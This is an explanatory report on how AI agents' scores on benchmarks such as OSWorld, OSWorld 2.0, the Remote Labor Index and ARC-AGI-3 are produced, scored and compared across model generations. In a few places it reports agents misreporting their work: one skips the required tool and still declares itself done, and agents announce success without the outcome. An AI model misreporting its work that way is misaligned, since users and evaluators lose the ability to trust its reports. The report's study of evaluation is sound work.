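# How AI agents' success rates on benchmarks rise from one model generation to the next

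## What an agentic benchmark measures

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it act. It clicks, types or runs a command, receives the result, and chooses its next action, repeating this until it finishes the task or runs out of time. An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents, with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

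Success rates have risen quickly from one model generation (a major release from a developer, such as GPT-5 or GPT-6) to the next. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary desktop computing and reported success rates of about 12% for the best agent and 72% for people. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed one model at 86%.

Readers need to know what goes into scores like these to compare an agent's score with the human one, particularly when the gap is a few points, and to judge whether the scores follow a curve regular enough to predict how the next generation will do. The easiest way to see what goes into a score is to follow one task.

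### One task, from instruction to verdict

OSWorld has 369 tasks, which run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Eight of them depend on Google Drive and often fail to load, so XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains the benchmark, says on the *OSWorld* project page that testers can drop those and run the other 361. The research group Epoch AI found in its *OSWorld* review that most tasks need fewer than ten steps and take a person a few minutes.

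The OSWorld documentation describes one task in full. The instruction is to save the webpage on the screen to the desktop as a PDF, with the default filename and the margins set to none. Before the agent starts, a configuration file launches Chrome and opens a particular blog post on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset to a saved state. Many OSWorld tasks start partway through an activity like this, because people tend to want help once they already have a document or a page open.

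A model can't operate a computer by itself, so it needs a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is the software that gives it tools, sends it observations and runs its loop of actions. In the simplest scaffold that Xie and colleagues used, the model receives a screenshot at every step, along with its last few observations and actions. It replies with one or more lines of Python code that move the mouse or press keys, for example to click at a given pixel. The scaffold runs the code, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The model can also reply WAIT, DONE or FAIL, which marks the task as impossible. In the 2024 tests, a run ended when the model replied DONE or FAIL, or after 15 steps or 30 minutes.

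The obvious way to do the PDF task is to open the print dialogue, choose to save as PDF, change the margin setting, pick the desktop folder, save, and return DONE. Agents often take less obvious routes. Xie and colleagues logged a four-action run in which an agent built on GPT-4V had to strip the subtitles from a video and save them as a separate file. The agent clicked once on the media player's menu bar, then opened a terminal and typed two commands, one to extract the subtitles and one to write a copy of the video without them.

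When the run ends, a script checks the result. For the PDF task, the script fetches the file at one exact path on the desktop, generates its own PDF from the same web address, and compares the two. An agent should therefore fail if it saves a perfect PDF in the downloads folder, or if it announces success without saving anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also distinguishes an agent's claims from the outcome in its engineering guidance on testing agents. An agent may end by telling the customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

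Scripts of this kind check the end state and mostly ignore how the agent got there. This allows for unexpected solutions, but it can also pass an agent that disregards part of its instructions. Xie and colleagues describe a task that asked for a clip to be cut from a video with GIMP, an image editor. The agent used a terminal command instead and declared itself done. Scripts can also reject good work because their writers foresaw only one right answer. OSWorld therefore lets a task list several acceptable end states, any of which counts as a pass. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes an overhaul of the benchmark in which the maintainers added more of these alternatives. They also made the PDF checks tolerate differences in margins and formatting, which matters for a task that asks for no margins.

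Thirty of the 369 original tasks are impossible because they ask for features that the software has dropped or never had. The correct response to these is FAIL, so an agent that immediately returned FAIL on every task would score 8.1%. A low success rate on this benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can complete any of the possible tasks. Of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, 21 scored below 8.1%.

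The score also depends as much on the scaffold and the step limit as on the model. In XLANG Lab's 2025 retest, OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% or 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take. It passed 50% in more elaborate scaffolds, where it did the planning and a second model located things on the screen. Other scaffolds allow more kinds of action. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, describes one that adds shell commands to the mouse and keyboard, which are typically all that the benchmark's main official baselines have. Two models' scores are comparable only if these conditions match.

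### Averaging the verdicts

To get a success rate, the testers add up the verdicts and divide by the number of tasks. With 361 tasks, each task counts for a little under 0.3 percentage points.

Most OSWorld tasks are scored 1 or 0, though the scripts can award a decimal in between when the agent partly achieves the goal. The human score of 72.36% is exactly 267 of the 369 tasks. GPT-4's 12.24%, the best agent score in the original OSWorld paper, works out to 45.18 tasks, and the fraction comes from partial credit on slide-editing tasks. Partial credit has a tiny effect there, but on benchmarks with longer tasks, the choice between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit changes the results a great deal.

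OSWorld 2.0 is a separate, harder benchmark than the original OSWorld, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to complete an expense claim by following a guide, taking amounts from receipts, and matching them against bank and email records. Halfway through, a new email arrives that changes what the agent should do. XLANG Lab and collaborators argue in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) that pass or fail is too coarse a score for work like this, because an agent that does nothing useful gets the same zero as one that completes nearly everything but misses a final check. They therefore test the end state of each task against a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average, and report two figures. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that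 the agent satisfies.

The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% on checkpoints in the same runs. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, its chance of passing 27 in a row would be less than one in ten million. The checkpoints it passed must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, with some tasks completed and others barely started or stuck partway.

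The two measures can rank agents differently. In the *OSWorld 2.0* results, GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but lower on finished tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). The measures can also show different rates of improvement. By August 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on finished tasks and 77.7% on partial credit. The first score is more than double that of Opus 4.8, while the second is about two fifths higher, so a claim that scores "doubled" means little without the scoring rule. Finished tasks matter more to somebody who wants an expense claim submitted, while partial credit is more useful to a researcher who wants to detect progress before agents can finish anything.

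### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A benchmark that runs each task only once doesn't measure this variation. The 86% on Yutori's list, for example, comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps.

Three measures describe success over one or more attempts at a task. Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The ordinary success rate estimates it when scoring is all-or-nothing. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Programmers adopted it for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working answer from among the failed ones. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where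 failed conversations can't be discarded.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistently they solve a given task. Imaginary agents A and B both have a success rate of 50%. Agent A has an even chance on every task, while agent B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. If each agent tries a task four times, A has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) of succeeding every time and a 93.75% chance of succeeding at least once. For B, both figures are 50% when averaged across all tasks.

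| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: even chance on every task | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Agent B: always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and testers have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Suppose they run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues count the possible groups of k runs, writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

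- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every run succeeded
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups with at least one success

They then average over all tasks. Simply raising the observed rate c/n to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky streaks raise the result by more than unlucky ones lower it. Applying the power to the benchmark's overall success rate is also wrong. It would give 6.25% for both agents in the table, which is off by a factor of eight for B.

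Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving the same tasks. On the retail half of τ-bench, an agent handles returns and exchanges for a simulated customer, and a script compares the shop's database with the correct end state. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks fairly reliably, while its results on many others varied from one attempt to the next.

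### What "reliability" can mean

People use the word "reliable" for at least three properties of an agent, and much confusion about rising scores comes from sliding between them.

In its loosest sense, "reliability" means the average success rate, so an agent that scores 86% is called more reliable than one that scores 60%.

Reliability can also mean repeatability, or consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Agents A and B have the same average success rate, but A fails at random while B fails predictably on certain tasks. A user can learn which tasks to give B, but has to check everything A does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mainly criticizes success rates for not distinguishing between these two kinds of agent.

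Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Agent A scores 0 and agent B scores 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because its results never vary, though its pass^k is zero. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0. The two rise together only when the success rate is above 50%. A new model generation can therefore succeed more often than the last and still be less consistent.

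Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rewords the instruction), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). In this report, "reliability" is similarly broad and means how dependably an agent completes its tasks, while "consistency" means only repeatability.

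The third use of a benchmark is to show how an agent's success rate changes with task length. An agent may be dependable on two-minute tasks and usually fail on two-hour ones, and a single average over a mixture of tasks will not show this. In the original OSWorld tests, one GPT-4V agent succeeded on 16.8% of tasks that took people under a minute and 4.6% of those that took over three minutes. Success also falls with length among much longer tasks. In the *OSWorld 2.0* results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163. Researchers often summarize this decline as a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

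## Published scores: how fast success rates have risen

On some benchmarks where agents completed almost no tasks two or three years ago, the best agents now match or beat the human score. The table gives the top score near each benchmark's launch and a few notable later scores. Its setup column uses three terms from Xie and colleagues. A general model is an all-purpose model that operates the computer by itself, while a specialized model is trained specifically for computer use. An agentic framework organizes one or more models of either kind into a workflow.

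| Benchmark | Date | Model or agent | Setup | Score | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | general model, 15 steps | 12.2% | 72.4% |
| | Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general model, 100 steps | 62.9% | |
| | Dec 2025 | Agent S3 | agentic framework, ten attempts | 72.6% | |
| | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's own test | 75% | |
| | Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | agentic framework, may run code | 90.2% | |
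| | Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | general model, 100 steps | 86.0% | |
| OSWorld 2.0 (finished tasks) | Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | several actions per step | 20.6% | — |
| | Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | leaderboard entry | 44.3% | |
| Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 | Manus | commercial agent | 2.5% | a professional's work is the pass mark |
| | Jul 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | coding agent plus a critic | 15.8% | |
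| | Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | high effort | 41.3% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | standard | 0.37% | 100% by construction |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | standard / adapted | 62.7% / 99.9% | |
| | Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% | |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted | 100% | |
| SWE-bench (full set) | Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | one reply, no agent | 2.0% | — |
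| SWE-bench Verified | 2026 | best reported | agents | about 95% | — |
| WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) | Jul 2023 | GPT-4 | general model | 14.4% | 78.2% |
| | Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | specialized model | 58.1% | |
| GAIA (questions that need web search and other tools) | Nov 2023 | GPT-4 | with plugins | 15% | 92% |
| | Feb 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | commercial agent | 67.4% | |

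In 2023, Zhou and colleagues published the first WebArena score, and Mialon and colleagues published the first GAIA score. OpenAI reported the later score on each benchmark.

### OSWorld

When agents passed the human score of 72.36% on OSWorld depends on which runs count. In Yutori's copy of the official results, Simular's Agent S3 scored 72.6% in December 2025 by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. Its lead over people was less than one task. With a single attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, it averaged 66.0%. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent reached 74.5% in February 2026 without repeated attempts. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March, but that score isn't on the official list. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was the first general model on that list to pass the human score, with 73.1% in April. All four passed it between 20 and 24 months after the original OSWorld paper.

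The top of the list mixes very different agents, so successive versions of one model under the same conditions give a better view of the rise. Anthropic's Sonnet models come closest to this. The maintainers ran three of them as general models under several step limits, once each:

| | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
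| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 2025) | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 followed in early 2026 and scored 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps. At that limit, the three upgrades added 5.8, 21.5 and 9.2 points, so the rise was uneven even within one model family.

The newer models also gained more from longer runs. Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 added 8.5 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and 20 to Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-4's 12% in 2024 came from runs limited to 15 steps, so it is best compared with Sonnet 4.5's 43% at 15 steps, not its 63% at 100. Even that comparison is inexact, because the maintainers repaired many of the tasks in July 2025.

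A better scaffold can raise a score as much as a new model does. The company Pointer built an agentic framework around Sonnet 4.6 and scored 81.5%, 9.4 points more than the model alone. That increase is slightly larger than the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Pointer's agent can run code as well as use the mouse and keyboard, and so can the Intelligence-Indeed Agent at the top of the list. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% is therefore the better measure of what a model can do through the screen alone. In either case, OSWorld has little room left for improvement. At 90.2%, an agent fails only about 35 tasks, and faults in the tasks may cause some of those failures.

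### OSWorld 2.0: starting low again

When a benchmark nears saturation, with scores too high to separate good models from better ones, its maintainers often publish a harder one, as XLANG Lab did with OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 had all scored between 73% and 76% on the original benchmark, above the human score. In the tests reported in *OSWorld 2.0*, they completed 2.8%, 4.6% and 4.6% of the tasks, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 83.5% to 20.6%.

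The median task is about 48 times longer than in the original benchmark. XLANG Lab found that agents carried out individual actions well but dropped constraints along the way, missed messages that arrived mid-task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. These habits are often harmless on a two-minute task.

Scores on the new benchmark then rose quickly, but not as quickly as some published figures suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for the new model, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores aren't comparable with the opening 20.6% from less than three months earlier, because they give partial credit and cover a subset of tasks that work without internet access, while the 20.6% counts only finished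 tasks. On partial credit, Opus 4.8 had already scored 54.8% in June.

Even two partial scores for the same model can differ. Opus 5 scored 77.7% on the public leaderboard in August, 7.5 points above OpenAI's figure for it on the offline subset. OpenAI also mentions that Anthropic had tested Claude Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading. The safest series to compare is the share of tasks finished, which rose from 20.6% to 44.3% in about two months.

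### The Remote Labor Index

Unlike OSWorld, whose makers wrote its tasks, the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of jobs that somebody had already done for pay. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and photorealistic images of an existing engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut.

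People judge the projects because a script can't check whether a ring looks right. Three evaluators read each brief and compare the agent's files with the professional's. Each evaluator passes the agent's version if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. The benchmark's success rate, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators took about 11 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the agents' work improves.

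At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, so Manus earned only 1.2% of what all the projects were worth ($1,720 of $143,991). Across all agents, about 36% of deliverables were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files.

The best score was 4.17%, or 10 projects, until a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety. The update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

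It is hard to tell how much of this increase came from the models, because the July tests also used much stronger scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety ran the agents in commercial coding tools, gave them control of a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and let each project run for up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. Some of the increase from 4.17% probably came from the critic, because its checks directly address missing and broken files.

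The three models in the July update shared this setup, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a difference between the models. However, Fable 5 also had three times the budget per project. Comparing July's 15.8% with November's 41.3% also requires assuming that Anthropic's scaffold, budget and judging were similar to the Center's.

The choice of judge alone can more than double a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. But it was far too lenient on newer models, passing GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%. One reason is that catching a bad deliverable can require operating the same professional software that agents find difficult. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge looking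 only at the picture would miss.

Even a high automation rate would leave out much of what freelancers do, because the projects exclude work with a team or back-and-forth with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks this self-contained can't show that AI could automate a whole profession.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 had the steepest rise, but its percentages reflect how few actions an agent needs compared with people, not just how often it succeeds. The benchmark, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 two-dimensional puzzle games. Each game has several levels and no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

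The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let h be the number of actions that a typical successful person needed on a level, and a the number that the agent needed. If the agent completes the level, its score is

- level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that matches the person gets 100%, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula printed in the report applies the maximum before squaring, which would allow 132%. But its text gives 115% as the highest possible score, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for these games, describes the official scorer as working that way too.)

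Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a human, gets 0.25 on each. Its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%, although it completed 60% of the levels.

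A low score can thus come from an agent that fails or from one that succeeds but takes many actions. At launch, low scores came mostly from failure. ARC Prize stops an agent when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and an agent that completed every level just inside that limit would score about 4%. The Decoder reported that the best model in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

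The next models hardly changed this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Scores then rose much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24, in a test that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes as too rushed to include the model's highest effort setting. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%.

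OpenAI objected to the standard setup, which produced all of these scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the scaffold kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

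ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup. News reports widely compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. TNW had published the same comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

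A common minimal scaffold is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is closer to how people use the models in OpenAI's products. Neither contains hints about the games. Such hints can make scores very misleading. In early tests for the technical report, a scaffold that researchers had designed around some of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

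By November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was reporting standard scores of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in the adapted setup. Most other models scored far lower. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for 15 releases between September 2 and November 17, without stating which setup each used. Six are above 96%, seven are at about 10% or below, and two fall in between. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, which helps explain why scores can stay near zero for months and then jump. ARC Prize had expected agents to solve games but waste many more actions than people. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

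### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests programming with 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. Claude 2 solved just under 2%, but it wasn't acting as an agent. A search program selected some files for it, and it wrote one answer without being able to run anything.

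The score of about 95% that AI developers had reached by 2026 is on SWE-bench Verified, a newer set of 500 problems that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers published in August 2024. Software developers had screened these problems to remove unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, in the best open-source scaffold of the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. Most of the remaining rise came on Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025. The overall rise from 2% to 95% therefore partly reflects the switch from one-shot answers to agents and the switch to cleaner tasks.

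### Comparing the rises

Scores on OSWorld took 20 to 24 months to rise from 12% to the human figure. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was under 8% on July 9, 2026, and effectively at the human baseline by September 2, less than two months later. That difference is much smaller under stricter comparisons. The September score depended on the adapted setup, and no model had reached 100% on the standard one by November. OSWorld's human figure is also an average success rate, while 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching a typical successful player on every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is already above that estimate, and it did so on games that ARC Prize made harder than the public ones.

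The Remote Labor Index has no human percentage score, so it doesn't provide a third measurement of how long agents took to reach human level. The best agent score on it passed 15% in July 2026 and 40% in November.

The largest gains from one release to the next also vary widely in size. The biggest is GPT-6 Astra's 55-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on standard ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5's task completion rate was 24 points higher than Opus 4.8's. The largest gain in the Sonnet series on OSWorld was 21.5 points. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 25.5 points higher than Fable 5, but Anthropic released another model in the family between them. GPT-5.5 gained less than 0.2 points over GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI-3, so a small gain from one release is weak evidence about the size of the next.

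Scores may be rising faster on newer benchmarks because progress is speeding up, but the way people build benchmarks would also produce some of this pattern. Designers want tasks that people can do and current models can't, and they can test drafts on the latest models. The models that score zero on a new benchmark in 2026 are therefore much stronger than those that did in 2024, and may need only one or two more abilities before their scores climb. On ARC-AGI-3, the squared scoring formula makes the rise even steeper, since halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

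### What changed along with the models

Best scores also reflect how much testers were willing to spend. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark. Opus 4.7 cost less than half as much, and its completion rate was only 2.4 percentage points lower. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task, and its score stopped rising at 13% to 14% even when it was allowed more steps. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because Fable 5's higher prices would otherwise have cut off too many projects. Raising the limit is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it means that the scores of 8.3% and 15.8% were achieved under different spending limits.

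Spending more doesn't always raise the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted setup for about $19,000. The adapted run cost less because the model retained its earlier reasoning and didn't have to work out the game again at every turn. Scores also depend on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives each model's highest score at any effort setting, which favors models with more settings.

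Newer models still score higher in some comparisons that keep most of these conditions the same. On OSWorld 2.0, with one action per step and a 500-step limit, Opus 4.8 finished 18.5% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 13.9%. But letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its score to 18.2%, almost as much as replacing it with the newer model. To separate the effect of better models from that of changes in the test setup in the original OSWorld's rise from 12% to 90%, testers would have to run the 2024 models on the repaired tasks in 2026 scaffolds, and the 2026 models in the 2024 scaffold with its 15-step limit.

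## Human baselines: where the comparison figure comes from

The human scores on OSWorld, WebArena and GAIA come from small studies of students and paid annotators. None of these studies was designed to test people who do such tasks for a living, and success was counted differently across the three benchmarks.

| | OSWorld | WebArena | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | computer science students | five computer science graduate students | paid annotators in the US |
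| Tasks attempted | all 369 | 170 of 812 | 623 draft questions, two people each |
| Time per task | median 112 seconds | mean 110 seconds | mean 7 to 18 minutes, by difficulty |
| Human score | 72.4% | 78.2% | 92% |

### The three studies

Xie and colleagues chose college students who had basic computer skills but had never seen the OSWorld tasks or used the programs in them. Some may therefore have been learning an image editor during the test. Their score was exactly 267 out of 369, so each task probably had one recorded pass or fail. The paper's section on human performance doesn't give the number of students, their pay, any time limit, or whether they could retry.

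The students scored between 70% and 75% in each of five broad categories, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that people perform evenly across computer tasks. Their success rates varied much more between individual programs. The students succeeded on 81% of the tasks in LibreOffice's slide editor, 62% in its spreadsheet, and 47% (7 of 15) in the email program Thunderbird.

WebArena's tasks come from templates with blanks to fill in, such as one for creating an account on one site that matches an account on another. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) took one task from each of 170 templates and gave the students largely the same guidelines as the agents. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other groups might score differently, because some tasks need knowledge that many people lack, such as what a merge request is (a proposal to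 add changes to a shared code project).

Human success rates can differ a lot even between similar groups. To compare WebArena with OSWorld, Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own participants, whose success rate was 88%, ten points above Zhou and colleagues' figure for the same benchmark. The two studies used different samples of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. An agent that scored 83% would exceed Zhou and colleagues' human baseline but fall short of Xie and colleagues'.

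Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, used human annotators both to check their questions and to measure human performance. Two annotators from Surge AI independently answered each draft question. A question counted as valid if both agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Only 68% of the drafts passed, and the researchers repaired or removed the rest. The 92% human baseline is the share of correct answers on valid questions alone.

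This rule pushes the human score up, because a question that defeats both annotators drops out. Suppose that every question is sound and each annotator independently has the same chance p of answering it correctly. Among the questions that remain, the share of correct answers is

- measured score = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

A measured 92% then corresponds to a true p of about 91%, so the effect is small. It would be larger if a few questions were much harder than the others, because those would be the most likely to be removed.

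Mialon and colleagues call the annotators who wrote and checked the questions non-experts, but they were well educated. 61% had a bachelor's degree, 26% a master's and 17% a doctorate (these figures add up to 104%). The paper doesn't give the number of annotators, though its percentages for age and sex would fit a group of 23.

### What reviews of human baselines found

Missing details like these are common. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They concluded that researchers need to run baseline studies more rigorously and describe them more fully to compare people with AI meaningfully.

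*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists the details a reader needs about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Of the three studies above, WebArena's comes closest to providing all of these details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, which covers much more than human baselines. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

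### Why people score below 100%

Zhou and colleagues reviewed recordings of the students' failed WebArena attempts and found that half of the failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the job partly done. One student gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time. Without these errors, the students would have scored about 89%.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, tests more cleanly whether the people or the answer key were wrong. Graduate researchers answered 33 of 40 questions correctly (82.5%), while the best model answered 24 correctly. The researchers then worked through all 40 again with the reference reasoning and agreed with every official answer, including the seven they had missed. Seeing the reasoning may have made them more willing to agree, but most likely they had made mistakes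 on questions they could solve.

Longer tasks give people more chances to make mistakes. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface components, three annotators each completed all 278 tasks in a validation set, where the median task took two actions. On OSWorld, the students succeeded on 85% of the tasks that took people under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and 50% of those that took longer. The tasks over three minutes account for 58 of the students' 102 failures. Part of this pattern may be circular, since students who struggle with a task also take longer to do it.

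Some OSWorld instructions are unclear. One task asks the user to align "the first textbox" on several slides, and two researchers at Epoch AI disagreed about whether that meant moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI found that the researcher who knew the conventions of a type of document or image was less likely to find such instructions hopelessly ambiguous. The unclear instructions therefore probably put students who were new to the software at a disadvantage.

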